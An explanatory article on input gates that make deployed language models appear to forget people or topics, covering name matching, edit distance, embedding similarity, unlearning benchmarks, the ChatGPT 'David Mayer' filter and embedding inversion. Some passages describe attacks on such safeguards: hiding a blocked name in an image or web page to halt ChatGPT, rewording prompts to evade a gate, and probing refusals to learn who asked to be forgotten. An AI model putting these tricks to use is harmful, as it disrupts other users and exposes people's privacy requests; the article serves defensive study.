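# Detecting prompts that ask for forgotten content: name matching, text similarity and how they fail

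## What the gate has to decide

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data, but a language model can still recite facts about someone after its operator has deleted the source documents. How Article 17 applies to a trained model is still an open legal question, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Researchers have since applied unlearning to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

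An *unlearning request* is a demand that a deployed model stop giving out certain content, such as facts about one person. An operator can meet it without changing the model by adding an *input gate*, which reads each prompt before the model answers and decides whether the prompt falls under a request. If it does, the user gets a refusal or the model gets an altered prompt, so the model seems to users to have forgotten the content.

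### Why leave the weights alone

A language model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can identify which ones hold a particular person's record. According to Bogen and colleagues, the dependable way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it. This is often too expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people might each request a removal.

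Methods that take less compute adjust the weights of the existing model. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the *forget set*, the examples that the request covers. Many others add ordinary training on a *retain set*, examples that the model must still answer. The model uses the same weights for both sets, so unlearning the forget set also damages its answers on the retain set. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) put a model through three successive rounds of unlearning requests about invented authors and scored its answers about the authors it was supposed to remember. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 0.973 before any unlearning. Under gradient ascent it fell to 0.715, then 0.320, then 0.003. Scores also fell under gentler methods, but much less, and one method still scored 0.815 after the third round.

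A gate can also register new requests faster than methods that rely on training. In a test with real people's data, Bae and colleagues measured between three and five and a half minutes per round of requests for methods that train the model or an attachment to it. Their own gate took 0.04 seconds to register a round and added 0.01 seconds to each prompt. The training times leave out the search for workable training settings, and the test model was small. Gradient-based unlearning takes more compute as the model grows, which is why Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, put a classifier in front of the model instead. They ran the design on 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters. An edited model also has to pass validation and approval before it goes back into service, as Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBD*, and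 new requests keep arriving in the meantime.

Sometimes a gate is the operator's only option. A company that builds its product on another firm's model usually reaches the model through an API, a programming interface that takes in text and sends text back. The company can't edit the model's weights because it has no access to them, but it can read the prompts that pass through its own servers.

A gate is convenient, but it leaves the knowledge in the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which takes the effect of training data out of a model, from *suppression*, which keeps content out of the model's outputs. A gate only suppresses, so anyone who obtains the weights, or finds a route to the model that bypasses the gate, can get the content back.

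Editing a model's weights has weaknesses too. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, can undo the edit, according to *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). Even full retraining without the forgotten content doesn't guarantee safe outputs, since a model can generalise to something close to what it never saw. Gates have a different drawback, which is that the operator has to keep some record of the forbidden content to recognise it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) raises this objection to a related method that pastes forgotten examples into the prompt, and it seems to apply to a saved list of people who asked to be forgotten as well.

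### One prompt, start to finish

The running example is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a writer whom researchers invented for TOFU, a benchmark described below. Suppose a request to forget covers everything about her, and a user then asks, "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" The dataset's answer, which *Cascade* (2026) reproduces, is that he is a civil engineer.

The gate in *CURaTE* is about as simple as such a system gets, so it makes a good first specimen.

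1. The request arrives as one or more texts, for instance the question "What are the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents?" A small model turns each text into an *embedding*, a vector built so that texts of similar meaning get similar vectors. The gate adds the vectors to its *store*. That completes the unlearning.
2. The user's prompt arrives, and the same small model embeds it.
3. The gate computes the *cosine similarity* between the prompt's vector and every vector in the store. This is the cosine of the angle between them, from -1 to 1. Only the highest value counts.
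4. The gate compares that value with a *threshold*. Below the threshold, the prompt goes to the language model and the user gets a normal answer. At or above it, the user gets a stock refusal such as "I don't know".

If the father question scores 0.91 against the stored question about her parents and the threshold is 0.70 (made-up numbers), the gate refuses. Other gates replace the cosine similarity with a name search, a word-overlap score or a classifier's probability, but the other steps hardly change.

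This layout was in use before it was applied to unlearning. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, a wrapper for correcting facts in a model without retraining it. SERAC keeps a cache of corrections, and a classifier estimates whether any of them applies to a new input. If one does, a second model answers in line with the correction. An unlearning gate can use the same design, with a refusal in place of the corrected answer.

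The system doesn't have to refuse a prompt that the gate flags. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a model that had never trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would be very unlikely to produce a canned refusal. They instead add noise to the prompt's embeddings inside the language model, so that it answers as if it had never trained on that text. This requires access to the model's input layer, which an ordinary API doesn't give. Xie and colleagues send the prompt to a small substitute model that never trained on the forget set. These choices affect what the user can infer from the reply, but none of them helps if the gate has misjudged the prompt.

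### Scope

The gate has to decide whether a prompt is in *scope*, meaning that a correct answer would disclose content the request covers, however the prompt is worded. The forget set is only a sample of the prompts in scope.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) say in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that earlier work often left this boundary vague, and that it is hard to draw because one has to work out which facts imply which others. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) offers a formal version, in which each example to forget stands for a whole class of related texts, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the class.

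In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model that should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. They want it to fail on reworded questions, questions that call Charles by another name, and the reverse question of who William's father is. They also include "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?", which is debatable because the model needs the forgotten fact to answer, but a bare date doesn't tell the user who the son is.

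How much a gate can lean on a name depends on what the request covers.

A request may cover *a whole person*. Then nearly every question that mentions Hsiao Yun-Hwa is in scope, and her name is strong evidence.

It may instead cover *selected facts about a person*, such as only her parents' occupations. The gate must then stop a question about her father but let through one about her genre, and her name doesn't distinguish them. The forbidden fact can also appear in the answer to a question that didn't ask for it. One TOFU question asks for an example of her work that her life experiences influenced. The reference answer names a book, *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership*, and adds that her father's work as a civil engineer influenced it. The gate checks only the question, which doesn't mention her parents.

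The request may also cover *a hazardous or copyrighted subject*, such as the making of biological weapons or the Harry Potter books. There may be no single name to look for, and whether content is forbidden can depend on how detailed it is. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want a model to keep general biology but lose expert-level virology, which puts the boundary inside a topic.

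For people and books, Liu, Wang and colleagues train the classifier on the entire forget set, which they argue captures the target completely. For hazardous knowledge, they train it on substitute examples and save the real questions for the test. Their argument about people looks too generous, because a finite list of questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa does not contain every question that would reveal information about her father.

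### Four kinds of prompt

With the request for all facts about Hsiao Yun-Hwa in force, four kinds of prompt cover most of what can go right or wrong.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| In scope and named | What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father? | Stop |
| In scope and unnamed | What does the father of the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* do for a living? | Stop |
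| Out of scope, shares the name | Put these names in alphabetical order: Robert Burns, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, Jane Austen. | Let through |
| Out of scope, similar in wording | What was the profession of Jane Austen's father? | Let through |

Prompts that don't name their subject occur in TOFU, which includes a question that gives a geology writer's birthplace and date of birth and asks for the writer's full name.

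Prompts that share the name seem to pose little difficulty in the table, because a request about a whole person leaves few of them. They become common when a request covers only selected facts, and they can be very hard to classify. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether SERAC leaves a model's behaviour alone on questions unrelated to a correction. SERAC scored 89.3 on questions about a neighbouring subject, but 33.1 on questions about an unrelated fact about the same subject. The classifier had probably learned to react to the subject and ignore the rest of the sentence. Training it on extra examples of unrelated questions raised the lower score to 63.4.

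Questions that only sound alike are just as easy to find. TOFU gives each invented author a set of attributes, including their parents' professions, so a question about one author's father is likely to resemble many questions in the retain set. Texts that are out of scope but closely resemble something in scope are called *hard negatives*, and developers use them to train and test gates.

### Counting the mistakes

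A gate can let through a prompt it should have stopped, or stop one it should have let through. Three rates describe how often this happens:

- *Recall* is the share of in-scope prompts that the gate catches.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of out-of-scope prompts that it wrongly catches.
- *Precision* is the share of caught prompts that really are in scope.

Recall is measured only on in-scope prompts and the false alarm rate only on out-of-scope ones, so neither depends on how large the groups are. Precision does, and this can mislead. Suppose a gate has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. On a test with 100 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope prompts, it flags 95 of the former and 1 of the latter, for a precision of 99%. On a public service where 100 prompts in a million concern the forgotten person, the same gate flags 95 of those and 9,999 out-of-scope prompts, and precision falls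 below 1%.

Lowering the threshold can only raise recall or leave it alone, and the same goes for the false alarm rate.

### The datasets

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, by having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors. GPT-4 had instructions to put the author's full name in every question. It did so in all but a few, which makes TOFU unusually easy for gates that look for names.

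WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, because a public list of the dangerous knowledge would be dangerous. Successful unlearning should lower accuracy towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

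*Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) built the RETURN dataset from 2,492 real people on Wikipedia, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could answer questions about 466 of them well, and the paper assigned 10% of those people to be forgotten and 90% to be retained. Bae and colleagues use RETURN for requests that cover only some details about a person, which makes it the harder test for any method that relies on names.

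In TOFU's largest split and RETURN's original split, a tenth of the material is in scope for forgetting. Live traffic would almost certainly contain far less, so precision measured on either benchmark would overstate the gate's precision in deployment.

### Who is asking

Most of this research assumes that users reach the model only through its interface. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, argue that privacy requests make little sense otherwise, because nobody can recall copies of weights that were public before the request. They also assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the forgotten content but does not craft prompts to defeat the gate or adapt them to earlier replies.

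For a request like Hsiao Yun-Hwa's, this assumption seems a fair description of most people. The job is still hard, because honest users also ask questions that don't name the author. Someone who has just finished *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* might wonder what the author's father did but not remember the author's name. The assumption fits hazardous knowledge badly, since the person the operator most wants to stop has every reason to try again with different words. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore allow for users who try to break the gate or the model behind it.

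## Matching names and keywords

Searching for the words "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is the way to recognise a prompt about that person that takes the least computation. The store is a list of names, and the gate needs no embeddings or training. The gate works in three steps.

1. Normalise the prompt. Usually this means lower case, single spaces and one standard form for apostrophes and hyphens. The names on the list go through the same conversion.
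2. Search the normalised prompt for each name.
3. If a name turns up, treat the prompt as in scope. If none does, pass the prompt to the model.

A name either appears in the prompt or it doesn't, so there is no threshold to choose. The list of names can also be long, because the Aho–Corasick algorithm, a standard method from 1975, merges them into a single search structure and finds every match in one pass over the prompt. Searching for ten thousand names takes little longer than searching for ten. When a request covers a book or a subject, the operator can list distinctive words instead. "Hogwarts" would work well for the Harry Potter books, because hardly anyone uses the word for anything else. Virology has few such words, since experts and students share most of the vocabulary.

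The search needs a rule about where words begin and end. A plain search for "hood" also finds "neighbourhood", so a sensible gate accepts a match only if no letter comes directly before or after it. This rule works in English but fails in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so a name nearly always has other characters right next to it.

### Looser matches

Exact search misses small variations in how people write a name. Developers can catch these variations in several ways, but each method causes false alarms or adds work.

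Folding removes differences that rarely matter. Case folding converts text to lower case. Accent folding splits a letter such as é into an e and an accent, then drops the accent, so that "Jose" matches "José". It doesn't change the Danish ø, which Unicode treats as a separate letter, or match the German spelling "Mueller" to "Müller". Folding can also delete hyphens and spaces, so that "Hsiao Yun Hwa" matches "Hsiao Yunhwa", but this removes the boundaries between words. If someone called Ana asked to be forgotten, the gate would then stop every prompt containing "an answer".

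An alias list adds other forms of the name by hand, such as a pen name, a maiden name or a nickname. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa it should at least contain "Yun-Hwa Hsiao", the Western order, and "Xiao Yunhua", the approximate spelling in pinyin, mainland China's standard romanisation. Long, distinctive aliases cause few false alarms, but a short one such as "Hsiao" would catch every question about anybody else called Hsiao as well as relevant prompts like "What did Hsiao's father do?" Somebody also has to supply the aliases, and storing them gives the operator more personal data about a person who wanted it to hold less.

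Edit distance catches misspellings that nobody thought to list. The edit distance between two strings, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To compute it, let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so d(i, 0) = i, and likewise d(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

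d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if letter i of the one string is the same as letter j of the other, and 1 if it isn't. For "xiao" and "hsiao" the values are:

| | (none) | h | s | i | a | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| i | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

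The edit distance between "hsiao" and "xiao" is in the bottom right corner. It is two: delete the h and change the s to an x. A gate that tolerates two edits will therefore match "Xiao". It will also match "ciao", which is two edits from "hsiao" as well, and so block any prompt that contains that word.

This problem is worst for short names. "Hood" is one edit from "good", "food" and "wood", and "Mayer" is one edit from "mayor". Comparing full names is much safer, because two edits to the thirteen characters of "hsiao yun-hwa" will rarely produce another real phrase. But "xiao yunhua" is four edits from the full name, so it still needs an alias. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "Hsaio", also counts as two edits, although it is one typing mistake. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts it as one. Neither distance helps when a user writes the name in Chinese characters,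 which share no letters with the stored form.

Entity linking is the task of identifying which person a name refers to. A linker finds text that looks like a name, looks up the people known by that name in a database, and uses the surrounding words to choose one of them, or none. The gate fires only if the chosen person is on its list. This is the only one of these techniques that can separate two people with the same name, and it can handle aliases if the database records them. However, most people who might file a privacy request are not famous enough to be in such a database. The linker also needs context, which a prompt such as "Who is David Mayer?" doesn't provide.

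### Keyword search on TOFU

The best-known result for plain name matching comes from Thaker and colleagues, who tested it on TOFU in 2024. Their filter searched the model's answer, not the user's question, and withheld any answer that named a forgotten author. They measured forget accuracy as the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and retain accuracy as the share of questions about other authors that it answered correctly. They could check correctness by exact comparison with the dataset's answers because the model had memorised most of them word for word.

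Forget accuracy was 1.00 when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, 0.94 at 5% and 0.92 at 10%. Retain accuracy was 1.0 in all three cases. The two larger forget sets contain 200 and 400 questions, so the method missed about 12 and 32 answers, respectively.

Thaker and colleagues attribute the success to the dataset, where nearly every question names exactly one author, and add that keyword matching is unlikely to be effective in general. On TOFU it had the best retain scores, but at 5% and 10% all three alternatives, each built on a language model, caught more of the forget questions. Their statement that it "easily outperforms" the other filters on TOFU is therefore too generous.

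Their explanation is about the questions, but the filter searched the answers, and a name can appear in one without the other. If a user asks about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father and the model replies "a civil engineer", an input gate catches the question and an output filter finds nothing. For the TOFU question that asks for the geology writer's name, only the output filter would find a match. The published rates therefore don't measure the recall of an input gate, though one would probably do about as well on TOFU, since so few questions omit the name. The misses presumably come from answers that left out the name, not from the length of the list, which doesn't affect whether a string search finds a name.

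One of TOFU's own metrics broke down completely under this filter. The truth ratio compares how readily a model produces false answers and true ones:

truth ratio = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded true answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model produces the answer, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length. Most of the reworded true answers contain the author's name. The filter blocks every such answer, so its probability is zero and calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero.

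Thaker and colleagues conclude that a metric should still be meaningful when applied to a baseline this simple. They also want benchmarks to contain "nontrivial dependencies among data points", so that the questions are harder to sort. One example would be a question that involves both a forgotten author and a remembered one. A high score on a benchmark without such questions is weak evidence for an elaborate gate, because a few lines of string search might score nearly as well.

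### Prompts without the name, and names without the person

Outside TOFU, people often leave names out. Someone who has been chatting about Hsiao Yun-Hwa will ask "What did her father do?", and a gate that checks only the latest message finds no name. If the gate searched the whole conversation, one mention of her name would block everything that follows, including an unrelated request to convert a recipe to grams. The gate could search only the last few messages, or a language model could first replace the pronoun with her name, though this is slower and the model can make mistakes.

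Descriptions are a bigger problem than nicknames, which can be matched if someone lists them. Folding and edit distance can't connect "the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership*" with "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", because the connection is a fact about the world, not a similarity between strings. An operator could add the book's title to the list, then her other titles, her prizes and her birthplace, but every addition would also block questions that have nothing to do with her.

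Name matching can also block prompts that aren't about the person, because some names are ordinary phrases. If a man called Mark Price asked to be forgotten, a gate that ignores capitalisation would block questions about the mark price, a standard term in futures trading. Case-sensitive matching would help a little, but many users type everything in lower case, and headlines often capitalise every word.

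Namesakes are a bigger problem, and no spelling rule can solve it. Suppose 500 people are called David Mayer, users ask about each of them equally often, and one of them has asked to be forgotten. The gate catches every question about that person, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 0.2% because it also blocks questions about the other 499, who made no request.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

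OpenAI had a name filter in ChatGPT for well over a year before the public took much notice. In late November 2024, users discovered that the chatbot could not finish a reply about David Mayer. It stopped partway, deleted what it had written and showed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt.

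Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University; Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard; David Faber, a CNBC presenter; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the effect to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, so developers using it could still get answers about all six people.

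In an essay for The Atlantic, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), Zittrain describes testing the filter on himself by asking ChatGPT who founded the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research centre he helped to start. ChatGPT named two colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it started again and then broke off. His name was not in the question, which suggests that the filter acted on the reply. An input gate with the same list would have let the question through. The match seems to have been exact, because ChatGPT answered normally when his name included his middle initial or when he asked it to write "banana" in place of his name.

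The filter seems to have started with Hood. In early 2023 ChatGPT claimed that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood had worked there but was never charged, and that his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. He threatened to sue. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, within the 28 days Hood had given it, and this may be when the first name filter appeared. If so, OpenAI responded to a complaint about one false claim by blocking everything about him.

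The other names were harder to explain. Turley had written in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, but he told reporters he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that people who looked him up had been getting an error message for more than a year. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list. Ars Technica wrote "we know why" in its headline, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that the Ars Technica report offered little more than speculation others had already published.

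OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. In mid-December it told Zittrain, as he reports in the Berkman Klein Center essay, that ChatGPT treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. Zittrain had never complained. OpenAI had spot-checked a few professors around 2023 and apparently added his name because of the fabrications it saw.

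Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to match, if any. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the same name as an alias, and the professor had trouble with travel, bank transfers and academic mail until he died in 2023, aged 94. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that OpenAI would not say whether the tool's behaviour was connected to him. If it was, he had been caught by two crude name lists in a row, either through mistaken identity or because he was singled out.

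The filter also limited what ChatGPT could do for other people named David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because a pupil had that name. The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could have included a listed name in its text to keep ChatGPT from summarising the page. Any filter that refuses everything containing a certain string has this weakness, because anyone can add the string to a text.

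OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer by 3 December 2024. ChatGPT then replied that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. That is a reasonable way to treat a common name when the prompt gives no context. A name gate could also ask first and refuse only if the user means the person on the list. The other five names still produced errors. In mid-December OpenAI told Zittrain that the patch from early 2023 was still largely unchanged and that something more refined was on its to-do list.

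Reuben Binns, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to make shared names unique. An operator could ask for a date of birth or an employer with each request to tell namesakes apart. That would help when a prompt says "David Mayer, the theatre historian", but not when it gives only the name, and the store would again become more sensitive.

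### What a refusal gives away

If only listed names produce a certain refusal, a user who gets that refusal can tell that the name is on the list. A user could find out whether a neighbour has made a request by typing the neighbour's name and comparing the reply with the reply for someone else. When the request covers selected facts, the user can learn more, because a refusal to answer a particular question hints at what the person wanted to hide.

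In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found that an outsider could identify forgotten names from a model's refusals alone, but could recover fewer of the forgotten questions when the refusals resembled ordinary ignorance. They studied models with altered weights rather than models with input gates. A name gate is probably easier to detect, since it reacts the same way every time.

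The David Mayer affair suggests that refusals can also mislead. The error messages showed that OpenAI had done something about certain names, and people guessed the reason. Many commenters decided that the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who had to tell the Guardian that he had not asked to be removed. ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" throughout. Zittrain, who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, also had to say publicly that he had not asked to be removed.

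The usual remedy is to imitate a model that knows nothing about the person. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa the reply might be "I'm not familiar with an author by that name", preferably in the words the model uses for invented names, which an operator can collect by asking it about invented people. Varying the refusal is not enough. The gate that Bae and colleagues built picks at random from 229 stock refusals, but some of them, such as "I can't answer that question", don't sound like ignorance. A stock reply can also reveal the gate if it arrives faster than the model could have written one.

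Pretending not to recognize a name works best for obscure people. It wouldn't help Turley, because a chatbot that can discuss other prominent law professors but has apparently never heard of him is nearly as conspicuous as an error message. It also misleads honest users, who can't tell whether the model lacks the information or its operator chose to block it. In the Berkman Klein Center essay, Zittrain argues that companies should disclose interventions like these, since they can reflect social and moral judgments. He points to Lumen, the center's public database of changes Google has made to search results after legal demands. But Lumen doesn't yet cover privacy removals, because of the complications. A public list of people who had asked to be forgotten would defeat the purpose of their requests. An operator could still publish how many names it blocks, and on what grounds, without identifying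 anyone.

### Requests for selected facts

Sometimes a person wants a chatbot to stop repeating only one detail about them. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint about such a case with the Austrian data protection authority. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI would neither correct nor delete it. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block prompts that contained the person's name, but that this would also block everything else about the person. Name filters do have this limitation, because they cannot block a date of birth alone. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which had not announced a decision by March 2025.

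The RETURN dataset can be used to quantify the problem. Bae and colleagues took 60 real people with 20 questions each and made 30 of them the targets of requests. For each target, they put 10 questions, which they assumed were the sensitive ones, in the forget set and the other 10 in the retain set. They did not test a name gate, but its score can be calculated from these counts if every question names its subject.

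The gate refuses all 20 questions about each of the 30 targets. It catches all 300 questions in the forget set, so recall is 100%, but it also refuses 300 harmless questions about the same people, so precision is 50%. The overall false alarm rate is 33% (300 of 900), but it is that low only because the gate passes all 600 questions about the 30 people who made no request. The more relevant rate is the one for harmless questions about the targets, which is 100%. Looser matching can't improve on this, and neither can entity linking, since it would correctly identify the person in all 600 questions about the targets.

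A test can easily miss this failure. Bae and colleagues also had GPT-4o write questions that resemble those in the forget set but have different answers, to test whether a gate refuses too much. For RETURN and TOFU, they told it to leave out every proper name so that it wouldn't make up false information about the people in the original questions. A name gate would let all of these questions through and get a perfect score. The questions are good hard negatives for a gate that compares wording, but they include no harmless prompts that share a name with the forget set.

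One fix is to require other keywords as well as the name. If the request covers only the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the gate could fire when a prompt contains her name, one of the words "father", "mother" or "parents", and one of "profession", "occupation", "job" or "work". It would catch "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" and let through a question about her favourite genre. But it would miss "How did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's dad earn a living?" and wrongly stop "Did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father ever comment on her work?" Adding "dad" and "earn" to the lists would catch the missed question but create false alarms on other prompts.

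Developers can also combine name matching with other signals, as in DRAGON, an unlearning system that adds a name match to another score. The name narrows the search to one person, and a second method has to determine what the user is asking about that person. A keyword list would work only if it covered every way of asking about, for example, a parent's job. An embedding is supposed to place those questions close together without a list.

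## Comparing the prompt with stored paraphrases

"What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" and "How did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's dad earn a living?" share almost no words apart from her name. A good embedding model gives them similar vectors because they are about the same fact, so one stored question can be enough to detect both. But questions about other people can have vectors just as close to the stored question's.

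### The largest cosine similarity

Let e(x) be the embedding of prompt x, and let the store contain the vectors s₁ to sₙ. The prompt's score is its cosine similarity to the nearest stored vector:

score(x) = max over i of cos(e(x), sᵢ), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

To get u · v, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. |u| is the length of u.

The embeddings in CURaTE have 768 entries, and no single entry has a meaning that people can interpret. Made-up vectors with three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. The first entry measures how much the text is about a parent's work, and the second measures how much it is about writing. The third is positive if the text is about Hsiao Yun-Hwa and negative if it is about anyone else.

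| Text | Role | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| What are the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents? | Stored | (4, 0, 1) |
| What genre does Hsiao Yun-Hwa write in? | Stored | (0, 4, 1) |
| What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father? | Prompt | (4, 1, 1) |
| What was the profession of Jane Austen's father? | Prompt | (4, 1, −1) |

For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father and the first stored question, u · v is 16 + 0 + 1 = 17. The vectors have lengths √18 and √17, so their cosine is 17 ÷ 17.49 = 0.97. The cosine with the second stored question is 5 ÷ 17.49 = 0.29. The score is the larger of the two, 0.97, so a gate with a threshold of 0.80 triggers a refusal.

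Taking the average instead would give 0.63, and the prompt would pass the check. Averages get worse as the store grows, because most stored questions are unrelated to any given prompt. With the maximum, however, a new vector can raise a prompt's score but never lower it, so every added request can create more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

The question about Jane Austen's father scores 15 ÷ 17.49 = 0.86, so this gate refuses that as well, wrongly.

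### DRAGON's store

*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fills the store with paraphrases of the questions to be forgotten. When a request to forget content arrives, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model running on the operator's own machines, writes four paraphrases of each question. The system keeps the one closest in meaning to the original, as measured by BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other using a language model's embeddings of the words in context. For privacy requests, the store keeps only the embedding of the chosen paraphrase.

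The store never contains the answers, so someone who stole it wouldn't find "civil engineer" there. But the questions themselves can reveal a lot. The TOFU question asking for the geology writer's name includes a birthplace and a date of birth. A paraphrase also has to keep any person's name in the original question, or it would match the same question about everybody else.

Keeping the closest of four rewordings helps avoid storing one that changes the question, but it also favours wording near the original. A more varied set of stored paraphrases would probably catch more prompts. Wang and colleagues tried choosing from six, eight and ten candidates, which made almost no difference on TOFU.

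The number of stored rewordings also made little difference. For the request covering 40 TOFU questions, the detector caught 97.5% with 10 rewordings in the store and all of them with 40. For the request covering 400, it caught 99.75% with 100 rewordings and all of them with 400. But these figures are weak evidence of how much the rewordings help, because DRAGON's score also counts a match on the author's name, which is enough to catch nearly every TOFU question. A test with the name match switched off would be more informative.

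### Recovering the text from the vectors

Wang and colleagues argue that storing embeddings of synthetic questions avoids keeping any real user data. People can often turn embeddings back into text, which weakens this argument.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents Vec2Text, a method that assumes the attacker has a stolen vector and can run the embedding model that produced it.

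1. A model trained on pairs of texts and vectors makes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen vector.
3. A second model reads the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, keeping the guesses whose vectors come closest.

The method's first guess was almost never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidates at each round, it recovered 92% of the 32-token passages word for word. A token is a word or a piece of one.

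Short texts are much easier to recover from their embeddings than long ones. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81. Stored questions are short, so they are among the easier texts to recover. Vec2Text exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, although it had not been trained on them.

The name is the most sensitive part of an unlearning store. Morris and colleagues tested how well the method recovers names from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with fake names. It recovered 89% of full names, but only 26% of the notes word for word. Some failures were near misses, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

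Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and got 94%. They also found that a released model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered less than 5% of 32-token texts, so an attacker would need a model trained for short questions.

Paraphrasing before embedding doesn't help much. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on 800 short instructions and on a paraphrase of each. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

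| Embedding model | Original instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 12.6% |
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 8.1% |

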